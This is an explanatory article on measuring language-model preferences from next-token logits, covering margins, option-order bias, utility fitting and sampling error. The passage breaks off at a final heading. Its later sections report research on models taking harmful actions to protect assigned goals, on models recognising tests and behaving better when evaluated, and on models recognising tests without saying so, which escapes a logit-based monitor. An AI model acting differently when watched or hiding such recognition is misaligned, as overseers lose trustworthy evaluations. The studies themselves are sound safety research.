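# Reading a language model's preferences from its next-token logits, and what this shows about its internal representations

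## What are next-token logits, and in what sense can a model have a preference?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Before producing each token, the model computes a number, called a next-token logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Most users never see the logits because the interface shows only the token the model produced.

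Researchers who want to know which of two options a model favours can pose a multiple-choice question and read the logits of the answer letters, instead of asking a hundred times and counting the replies. This takes little compute and gives a number rather than just a letter. It is harder to say what the number measures, because economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a preference is, and because the logits are the end of a computation and don't show most of it.

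### From a prompt to a token

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) give an example of the decision problems they put to models. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%; portfolio B has 12% and 20%. The prompt asks for only A or B and ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token is the answer. Researchers call this a forced choice.

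The software first cuts the prompt into tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are separate tokens with their own logits in the vocabularies that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) worked with in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each token of the prompt as 1,600 numbers, according to nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*.

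From there each position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream. GPT-2's largest version has 48 layers, and every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, a layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "Option" comes to depend on the returns and risks stated several lines above it. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at its own position. All the numbers that the network computes along the way, in the stream and inside the layers, are its activations. (Many papers, Ferrando and colleagues' among them, use "representations" for the same thing.)

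After the last layer only the vector at the last position matters for the next token. It goes through three more operations, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes in one line:

$$y = \text{Softmax}(\text{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

Here $h_L$ is the residual-stream vector after the last layer, and LN is the final normalisation. In its standard form, LN subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry; newer models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction. Either way, the result depends on the vector's direction but not its length.

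$W_U$ is the unembedding, a table of learned weights with one column for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the normalised final vector entry by entry with that token's column and sums the products. The logit therefore measures how well the vector lines up with the column. The logit of "A" scores the token "A" as the next piece of text, and it becomes a score for portfolio A only because the prompt has tied the letter to the portfolio.

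Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ for the temperature, a positive number that the user sets:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "A", 1.6 for "B" and −1.0 for "Sure", which might begin a chatty reply, and all other tokens have logits low enough to ignore. At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 4.95 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 12.71, gives the probabilities.

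| Token | Logit | Log-probability | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 2.0 | −0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| "B" | 1.6 | −0.94 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| "Sure" | −1.0 | −3.54 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

The first three numeric columns are easy to confuse, and papers sometimes switch between them. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the whole vocabulary sum to 1. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and zero would mean certainty. A logit has no fixed reference point. Adding 10 to every logit in the example multiplies every exponential and their sum by $e^{10}$, which cancels in the division and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A logit of 2.0 is therefore meaningless by itself, and comparing the logit of "A" under one prompt with the logit of "A" under another is a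 mistake unless something else fixes the scale.

At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' logits under the same prompt equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because each log-probability is the logit minus a constant that all tokens share. In the example, that constant is 2.54 (the logarithm of 12.71), and the gap between "A" and "B" is 0.4 in both columns, which corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1. This gap is called the logit margin, and researchers usually use it to measure a preference.

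Temperature multiplies every logit by the same number, which changes the probabilities, whereas adding the same number to every logit does not. A low temperature widens the gaps between logits and a high one shrinks them, but the order of the tokens stays the same. Buchanan and Foster use an equivalent description that is familiar to economists. Sampling a token at temperature $\tau$ is the same as adding an independent random shock to each logit, drawn from a bell-like distribution (the Gumbel) and scaled by $\tau$, and then choosing the token with the highest total. In the example at temperature 1, "B" has the highest total 39% of the time.

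The last step is decoding, which means choosing one token from the distribution. The program may sample, or it may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), which is the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero. In the example, greedy decoding prints "A", and it would also print "A" if the probability of "A" were 0.99. But raising the logit of "B" by 0.5 would change the printed answer to "B", even though the distribution would change only modestly. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

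### What "preference" covers

In the example, the model favours A over B, by 0.58 to 0.39. In much of the recent literature on language models, calling this a preference adds little to those numbers. A preference is a tendency to favour one option over another under a stated elicitation. The elicitation consists of the wording of the question, the order and labels of the options, any standing instructions that precede the question, and the required form of the reply.

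Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as stable dispositions to choose. How stable a model's choices are depends on the case. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues found that prompt framing, such as masking the social context of a money-sharing game, shifted the choices of the models they examined. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences estimated from dedicated questionnaires gave more weight to a partner's payoff than the same models' choices in strategic games did. A report that a model "prefers A" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the preference was elicited.

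Does such a tendency count as a preference? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. Economists once derived these rankings from pleasure, so that a person preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and treated the ranking itself as the starting point. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. According to the encyclopedia, most economists did not go that far.

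Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views of preference. Behaviourists think a preference only re-describes a pattern in what someone does, while mentalists think it is a real but unobservable state, like an electron, that explains the pattern. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists, and one of their arguments applies well to language models. They argue that a theory can be about something other than its evidence, as when archaeologists use pots to support theories about how people lived. By the same reasoning, even if choices or logits are the only evidence anyone has collected, they can be evidence of something further inside the system. Francesco Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, rejects both views. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have quite different underlying causes.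 Of the three views, his is closest to current practice with models, where researchers first measure the tendency and then investigate its cause separately.

Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule has exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice, in which an agent picks the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. They conclude that the logits play the role of utility. On this view, a researcher can read utility directly from an open model, whereas economists have to infer people's utility from their choices. The proof is sound, but it holds for any logits. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has the highest "utility" in the same sense, yet nobody would say that the model prefers Paris. Buchanan and Foster recognize this, so they test whether models meet the consistency conditions of economic theory, which the architecture does not guarantee.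 Their models rank assets consistently and reject clearly worse ones, but do less well when irrelevant features of the menu change.

The word "preference" is also used for several other things, including human preference data. After a model's initial training, developers often refine it using pairs of responses in which a human or AI rater has marked the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to widen the gap between the log-probability of the marked response and that of the other. These preferences describe the raters, and the model can end up with different tendencies. Razin and colleagues trained small models on single prompts with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and probability moved to "Yes". Training can therefore widen the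 gap between two answers as intended while making both less likely and an answer that the raters never endorsed more likely.

Even by this thin standard, a model can predict a preference that is not its own. If the prompt asks which portfolio a retired teacher would pick, the logits of "A" and "B" are a prediction about teachers. But it can be hard to tell a model's own preference from a prediction of someone else's. A sentence that begins "I choose Option" could come from a questionnaire that a person filled in, and a model that has learned to continue human text may complete it as that person would. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that the preferences a model displays may be those of the persona, or character, it has adopted. Under an "evil" persona prompt, the task preferences of Google's model Gemma-3-27B had a weak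 negative correlation (−0.15) with its default ones.

A person who prefers coffee to tea usually likes coffee, so the word "preference" can suggest that a machine has feelings too, but nothing in a logit supports this. Wang and colleagues study dispositions to choose so that they can leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) assumes that models lack sentience and reports massive self-preference in eight of them, over 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. The assumption and the finding are consistent if "preference" means a tendency to choose.

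The tendency is hardest to distinguish from an internal state that causes it. Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as activations that encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context. In their example, a system could represent ice cream as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation). A model can have a tendency to choose without any such state. In the portfolio example, the margin of 0.4 might come from an internal weighing of return against risk, or equally from a slight bias towards answering "A" or naming whatever the prompt lists first. Gilg and colleagues call something an evaluative representation only if it predicts choices across tasks and contexts, it shifts when the model's preference shifts, and changing it changes the choice. Logits alone cannot meet the last condition, because they are where the effect of that change is measured.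 Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a similar division by examining internal representations and dispositions to act separately when they ask whether models have beliefs and desires.

### The answer, the distribution and the activations

A researcher can therefore measure at different depths. The decoded answer is the shallowest measurement and the easiest to get, at one letter per run. The next level is the output distribution, which gives a logit or probability for each token in the vocabulary, but researchers can't always get it. Developers offer many models only through an online interface (an API), and Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, complain that many of these APIs do not expose log-probabilities. Buchanan and Foster therefore read the logits of open-weight models,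 whose parameters anyone can download, but had to use repeated sampling for the proprietary ones.

A model computes its activations before its next-token logits, and it has far more activations than logits. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the largest GPT-2 writes about 7.7 million numbers into the residual stream (100 positions × 48 layers × 1,600 numbers per vector). The unembedding computes the next-token logits from only the 1,600 at the last position and layer. Nostalgebraist translated intermediate layers into vocabulary scores, a technique now known as the logit lens, but suspected that the activations also hold information that no such translation would reveal. Other methods train a small classifier, called a probe, directly on the activations.

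The output distribution reveals a small fact about the activations behind it. If "A" has a higher logit than "B", the final normalised vector has a larger dot product with the unembedding column for "A" than with the column for "B", and the difference between the logits is exactly the difference between the dot products. This doesn't show whether earlier layers compared the two portfolios at all, whether they encoded one as better, or whether the same state would guide the model's choice if the question came in another form.

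## How is a preference calculated from logits?

The measurement starts with a forced-choice prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world as options A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". With a chat model, the preference is read from the logits for the first token of the reply. For a model that only continues text, the prompt needs to end with a phrase like "I choose Option", as the portfolio prompt does.

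### From two labels to a margin

Most vocabularies contain several tokens for the same label. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, asked Google's Gemma-2-9B to pick 1, 2 or 3 in a points game where the prompt attached pain or pleasure to one of the numbers. The answer "2" could be the bare digit or come with a space or a line break in front, and Bianco and Shiller pooled these variants by log-sum-exp. For a label $A$ whose variants form the set $V_A$, the pooled logit is

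$$z_A = \log \sum_{v \in V_A} e^{z_v}$$

The probability that the model writes some version of "A" is the sum of the probabilities of the versions. Taking the log-sum-exp of their logits gives the logit that a single token would need to have that same probability. Combining the versions can change which option comes out ahead. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "A", 1.0 for "A" with a space in front, 1.6 for "B" and 1.7 for "B" with a space in front. A leads by 0.4 if we compare only the versions without a space, but the combined logits are 2.31 for A and 2.34 for B, so B leads by 0.03.

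A researcher has to choose the variants carefully, because "A" is also an English article. A reply that starts "A car would be more useful" may mean option B. Using digits as labels avoids this problem, and so does a prompt that leaves room only for a label.

Subtracting one pooled logit from the other gives the logit margin $d$, and the logistic function turns the margin into a probability:

$$d = z_X - z_Y, \qquad P(X \text{ over } Y) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

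Here $z_X$ is the pooled logit of whichever label stands for option X in that prompt. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, applied this to conflicts in which a model can keep its assigned goal only by doing harm. A positive margin indicated a preference for the harmful action and a negative one a preference for refusal. They note that restricting the answer to two labels excludes every other response, including safe alternatives the model might have suggested if it could answer freely.

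For this reason, every margin should be reported with the off-option mass, the probability on tokens other than the two options. Suppose one prompt gives A and B probabilities of 0.57 and 0.38, and another gives them 0.03 and 0.02. Both prompts give a margin of 0.41 and a logistic output of 0.60, but with the second, 95% of the probability goes to other tokens, perhaps the opening of a refusal. Reporting that 0.60 as the model's preference would be misleading. Bianco and Shiller reported both the probability of "2" over the whole vocabulary and its share of the combined probability of "2" and "3".

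Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that off-option mass can't change which option wins if it is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options. This holds even if all of it consists of other ways of saying the runner-up. In the portfolio example, the gap is 0.19 and the off-option mass is 0.03, which is too little to overturn A's lead.

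Listing the options in the prompt and adding one or two worked examples usually moves probability onto the labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that with two examples, alternative wordings of the options could have changed the answers of instruction-tuned models in at most 5% of cases. But for some models without instruction tuning, including OPT 30B, listing the options substantially lowered accuracy even though it raised the probability on them. So when little probability falls outside the options, the model is following the answer format, but the margin between the options can still be a poor guide to anything else.

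### Swapping the options

One margin mixes the preference with any bias towards the first place in the list, so the researcher runs the prompt again with the options swapped. Suppose option X has a margin of +1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. If the bias simply adds to the margin, then

$$\text{preference} + \text{bias} = 1.5, \qquad \text{preference} - \text{bias} = -0.5$$

The preference is the mean of the two margins, 0.5, and the bias towards the first position is half their difference, 1.0. In this example the bias is twice as large as the preference, so either prompt alone would have been misleading.

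| | Margin for X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| X listed first | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| X listed second | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Applying the logistic function to the mean margin gives 0.62, whereas averaging the two probabilities gives 0.60. Jaipersaud and Creager point out that the two calculations do not always agree. The logistic curve is steepest at a margin of zero and flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Starting from a margin of 0.5, adding the first-place bonus of 1.0 raises the probability by 0.20, but subtracting it lowers the probability by 0.24, so the average falls below 0.62.

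The discrepancy is small here and grows with the bias. With the same preference of 0.5 and a bias of 4, the margins are 4.5 and −3.5, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.03. The mean probability is 0.51, while the mean margin is still 0.5. Averaged probabilities predict how often the model would pick X if a coin toss decided the order. For estimating the preference with the bias removed, averaging the margins first is better, provided the bias adds to them. Two prompts can't test that assumption, because any two margins fit the two equations exactly.

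If the first option is always called A, the estimated position bias also includes any bias toward the letter A. Separating the two requires prompts that list B first. Wording can also affect the margin, so the researcher writes several paraphrases, computes a counterbalanced margin for each, and reports the spread along with the mean. Jaipersaud and Creager average over paraphrases and option orders within one form of elicitation but not across forms, because the differences between forms are part of what they study.

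### Options longer than one token

Not every question has labels. A researcher may want to know how strongly a model favours "a glass of orange juice" over "tea" as the next words of a sentence. The model gives a logit only to single tokens, but multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole string, and in logarithms this becomes a sum. For an option $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$ after a prompt $x$,

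$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

For each option, the researcher appends its text to the prompt and runs the model once. One run is enough because it produces logits at every position, and these give the probability of each token in the option given the tokens before it.

Each extra token can only lower the sum, so summed scores tend to favour short options. Biderman and colleagues describe the usual remedy of dividing by the option's length, in either tokens or bytes. Dividing by bytes makes the adjustment independent of how a particular model splits words into tokens. The choice of scoring method can change which option wins, and the logits don't determine which method is right. If "tea" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and the five tokens of "a glass of orange juice" have log-probabilities of −3.0, −1.5, −0.1, −1.4 and −0.2, then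 tea wins on the sum (−2.0 against −6.2), but orange juice wins on the average per token (−1.24 against −2.0).

A space at the end of the prompt can also distort the score, because the option's first token may then be one that rarely follows a space in the training data. Biderman and colleagues' evaluation software therefore moves the space to the start of the option.

Length normalisation does not correct for synonyms. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses the question of what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not a listed one. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may win even though the model favours baths. This effect, called surface form competition, lowers the score of any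 option that has many common paraphrases.

Their correction divides the option's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a short, neutral stub $x_0$, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)}$$

A rare phrase has a small denominator, so it no longer scores low just because it is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% with raw probability to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging per token reached 77.2%. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that the correction helps when the prompt leaves out the answer options, and generally hurts when the prompt includes them and the model benefits from seeing them.

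The correction can also remove some of the preference itself, because it divides by the word's probability after the stub. When the stub is "I would rather have", a high probability for "coffee" comes partly from how often people write the word and partly, perhaps, from the tendency the researcher wants to measure.

Scoring labels avoids most of these problems. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of getting an answer from four models on questions about irony, metaphor and other non-literal language. Different methods gave different results for the same model. Scoring labels was the most stable method and worked best for all but one model, although the study used a single set of English items.

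The model must be able to use option labels. Biderman and colleagues tested models on school science questions, mostly with four options, both by scoring the answers as text and by scoring lettered options. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 50.1% with text to 72.4% with letters, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B's fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to chance. For a model like GPT-NeoX-20B, the margin between letters would be little evidence of how it ranks the options, even if it put almost no probability on tokens other than the option letters.

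### From pairs to utilities

A margin compares two options. To rank fifty, or to say how much better one is than another on a common scale, researchers fit a utility model, which gives each option a score chosen so that differences between scores reproduce the pairwise results. In the Bradley-Terry model, option $x$ has a utility $u_x$ and

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma(u_x - u_y)$$

where $x \succ y$ means that the model prefers $x$ to $y$. Since the logistic function also links margins to probabilities, the margin between two options is a direct estimate of the difference between their utilities. Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing, so by convention they average to zero.

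Suppose X beats Y by a margin of 0.5, Y beats Z by 0.8, and X beats Z by 1.0. No set of utilities fits exactly, because 0.5 and 0.8 add up to 1.3. The least-squares fit gives each option the sum of its margins over the others divided by three, which comes to 0.5 for X, 0.1 for Y and −0.6 for Z. These predict margins of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, each off by 0.1. Had Z beaten X by 1.0 instead, the preferences would run in a circle. The same formula would then put Y above X, contrary to the measurement, and the bad fit would be the sign that no single scale describes the choices. (In practice most researchers fit the probabilities by maximum likelihood, but the idea is the same.)

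Jaipersaud and Creager fitted Bradley-Terry models to probabilities read from the logits of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They had the model compare goals by how bad it would be to lose them, and harms by how severe they were. The fitted order matched the measured direction for 99% of the pairs of goals and 98% of the pairs of harms. That is a very good fit, though many of the comparisons were lopsided, as harms ranged from minor delays to a hundred deaths. In a harder test, the two scales added together explained over half of the variation in choices between a goal and a harm that were not used to fit the scales.

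The Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, treats each option's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and not the logistic function):

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. Each option has its own variance, so the model can be more consistent about some options than others. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the option with the higher mean 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so 69% of the time.

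### The case of *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model's choices are coherent enough to count as a value system. They wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had models choose between two at a time. They report results for 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, although their appendix lists 28 open models.

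With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the Thurstone model to a random set of pairs, then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

The probabilities are estimated from samples. Most experiments ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, presented the options in both orders, and pooled the counts of "A" and "B".

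| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Completeness, transitivity, fit of the utility model | Sampled letters |
| Attitudes to lotteries, political values, exchange rates between lives, power, changes to the model's own values | Utilities fitted to sampled letters |
| Choices in open-ended questions | Generated text, compared with the fitted utilities |
| Internal representations of utility | Activations, with sampled choices as the training target |
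| Retraining a Llama model towards a simulated citizens' assembly | Probabilities of the label tokens in the training objective, with the assembly's sampled votes as targets |

Only the retraining uses the output distribution directly, and it does so to change preferences rather than measure them. Sampling needs only text, so it works the same way for open and proprietary models.

In economics, preferences are complete if an agent can rank any two outcomes (a tie counts) and transitive if they contain no cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model chose on average, across both option orders. Larger models were more decisive. As they acknowledge, decisive choices could still be arbitrary, so they also drew random triples of outcomes and computed the probability of a cycle. It was below 1% for the largest models,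 compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss, since two of the eight possible results for a triple are cycles. The Thurstone model also predicted choices more accurately as models grew. This accuracy depends only on which option is predicted to win, so a prediction of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

The low rate of cycles is hard to dismiss as noise, and it means that the largest models choose according to something close to a single ranking. It doesn't show what that ranking is based on, since a model that always chose the more pleasant-sounding sentence would also produce no cycles.

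The trend with scale is more open to question. Mazeika and colleagues plot decisiveness and cycles against MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model that handles lettered options badly will score poorly on MMLU and will also look indecisive and inconsistent in a forced choice between A and B, whatever it favours. Some of the apparent growth of a value system could therefore be improvement at answering this kind of question. Reporting off-option mass and label bias for the small models would help distinguish the two.

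Using logits would probably not have changed the broad ranking that Mazeika and colleagues found, since the fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed with sampling temperature (correlations were above 0.99). It would have made a difference in close comparisons. Pooling counts over both orders is the same as averaging probabilities, so a model with a real margin of 0.5 and a position bias of 4 comes out at 51 to 49, which looks like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do express indifference by always answering "A", but others dispute this. With logits, Mazeika and colleagues could have computed the mean margin and the bias separately for the open models.

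### Which models give access to the numbers

The calculations above need only the full logits of an open-weight model, but commercial services offer less. OpenAI's API reference lists log-probabilities as an optional addition to the model's messages. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. The documentation of ExOpenAI, an independent library for the same service, also describes a list of 20. Some models may not support this option, so a researcher should first test the request on the exact model they plan to use.

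The top twenty log-probabilities are often enough to calculate the margin. They differ by the same amounts as the logits, so the margin is exact if every variant of both labels is on the list. If a label is missing, the list still gives a bound. Suppose "A" has a log-probability of −0.02, no form of "B" appears, and the last token listed has −12. Any single token for "B" is then at least 11.98 below "A", although combining several missing variants could make the difference slightly smaller. Subtracting the visible labels' probabilities from 1 gives an upper limit on the off-option mass. Hosted models do not always return identical log-probabilities for identical prompts, so it helps to send the same request several times.

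If a service doesn't expose log-probabilities, researchers can only estimate a preference by sampling responses. Providers can also withdraw access to a model. After Tsvilodub and colleagues finished their comparison, OpenAI disabled the endpoints for two of the four models they had used, so other researchers can no longer rerun that part of the study.

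## What do logits show that sampled answers do not?

A sampled answer is one draw from the distribution that the logits describe. With enough draws, the share of "A" answers approaches the probability of "A", which can be computed from the logits after a single run. For rare answers, estimating the probability by sampling can take an impractical number of runs.

In the portfolio example, "A" has a probability of 0.58. The standard error of a share $p$ estimated from $n$ yes-or-no outcomes, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it, is

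$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.58, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.16. In about 20% of such experiments "A" would appear fewer than five times, which would wrongly suggest a preference for the other answer, and in another 22% it would appear exactly five times, which would suggest no preference. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 2,400 samples. One forward pass (one run of the network over the prompt) gives the 0.58 directly.

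An answer with a probability of 0.0001 has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 samples. A researcher would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when an output's probability is far below $1/n$, the fraction of $n$ samples containing it is almost always zero, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

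The same problem arises when a model strongly prefers one answer, because it rarely gives the rejected one. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers.

| Logit margin for A | Probability of "A" | Chance that 100 samples all say "A" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 51% |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 91% |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 99.9% |

Margins of 7 and 12 look the same in most samples of 100. The forward pass that gives the margin distinguishes them at once.

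*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such small probabilities to predict failures that testing may miss. A developer may test a model on a thousand harmful requests, see a thousand refusals, and release it to users who send far more. The probability of a harmful reply varies between requests even when the model refuses them all, and Jones and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. In most experiments they calculated the probability of a fixed reply, which takes one pass through the model per request. They acknowledge that this probability may not reflect how often the model would give useful instructions in some other wording. Sampling does capture other wordings,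 but it takes much more computation.

### One prompt, measured exactly

The logits give an exact probability only for the prompt that the researcher ran. Miller splits the variance of an average over $n$ questions into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

For a preference, $x$ is the probability of choosing option X under one prompt, and $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much that probability varies across prompts. The second term is the noise from sampling a single answer. Reading the logits removes this noise but does not change $\text{Var}(x)$.

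In Miller's example, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the two terms 1/12 and 1/6. Compared with sampling one answer per question, using logits cuts the variance by two thirds. Sampling two answers cuts it by one third and sampling six cuts it by five ninths, and no amount of sampling can do better than the logits. With 25 independent prompts, the standard error would be 0.10 from single samples and 0.058 from logits. With only one prompt, the researcher learns nothing about $\text{Var}(x)$, however precise the probability is.

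Related prompts also give less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so asking fifty questions in ten paraphrases each does not give 500 independent measurements. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

Setting the temperature to zero makes answers repeatable, but it is a poor substitute for reading the probabilities because it rounds both 0.58 and 0.99 to 1. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rounding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If they are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead, it also moves the average from 2/3 to 3/4.

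### How likely is a model to write "The user might be testing"?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers usually check for this awareness by having a second model read the reasoning that the first one writes before its answer and flag any mention of a test. Such mentions are often rare, so the check can require many complete responses, or rollouts, for every prompt.

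In June 2026 Goodfire, a company that researches the internals of AI models, published *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, in which Aranguri measures how likely a model is to mention a test, whether or not it does so. At each sentence boundary in the model's reasoning, the method appends "The user might be testing" and multiplies the probabilities of the phrase's tokens to get the probability that the model would have written it there. Since the phrase is the same for every prompt, its length doesn't favour one prompt over another.

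Aranguri tried it on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI. The test prompts came from Fortress, a benchmark on risks to national security and public safety, and the ordinary prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A prompt's score was the highest probability that the sentence reached anywhere in the reasoning. GPT-5.4 also judged up to 100 rollouts per prompt, and the comparison score was the share of those rollouts that mentioned a test.

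The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The logit monitor reached 0.79 from a single rollout, while the judge levelled off at 0.75 even with 100 rollouts. Before the model had written any reasoning, the monitor reached 0.74, or 0.83 with a different sentence, "This is clearly a test".

A gain from 0.75 to 0.79 is modest, and the two sets of prompts differ in more than whether they are tests. Fortress prompts ask about dangerous subjects, and a model might write "The user might be testing my limits" in reply to any alarming request. Aranguri's second task partly addresses this by comparing Fortress prompts with one another, to predict which would produce at least one mention of a test in 100 rollouts. The monitor scored 0.77 before any reasoning, and with one rollout it beat the judge with ten.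 The monitor's advantage over 100 judged rollouts in separating tests from ordinary prompts also held for another model, Qwen 3 32B, and for another set of test prompts. However, those test prompts came with system prompts and the ordinary ones did not, which may have made them easier to separate.

On Fortress, whether a rollout mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variance in the score, while whether any rollout from the same prompt mentioned one explained 24.9%. So the tendency depends mostly on the prompt, and whether a single response expresses it is largely chance. That chance can still affect what the model does next, because Aranguri and Bloom found earlier that sentences about being tested make Kimi refuse more often once they are in its reasoning.

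Only 13.3% of the sentences that the judge flagged began with "The user might be testing", so it is surprising that this one sentence did so well. The choice of sentence still matters, because the probability of this one correlated at 0.59 with that of "This is clearly a test" but at only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario". Aranguri also spent a few hours trying to contrast test sentences with deployment sentences, which would have given something closer to a logit margin, but has not succeeded so far. Models rarely write that they are in real use, so it is unclear what the deployment sentence should be.

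The method also works only if the model is disposed to write the sentence. If training has taught a model to recognise tests without mentioning them, the probability may stay low however clearly the model recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards, but brought them up less often unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of six models that almost never mentioned a test. A low score from the logit monitor is therefore weak evidence that a model takes a prompt to be real use.

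### The full distribution of a verdict

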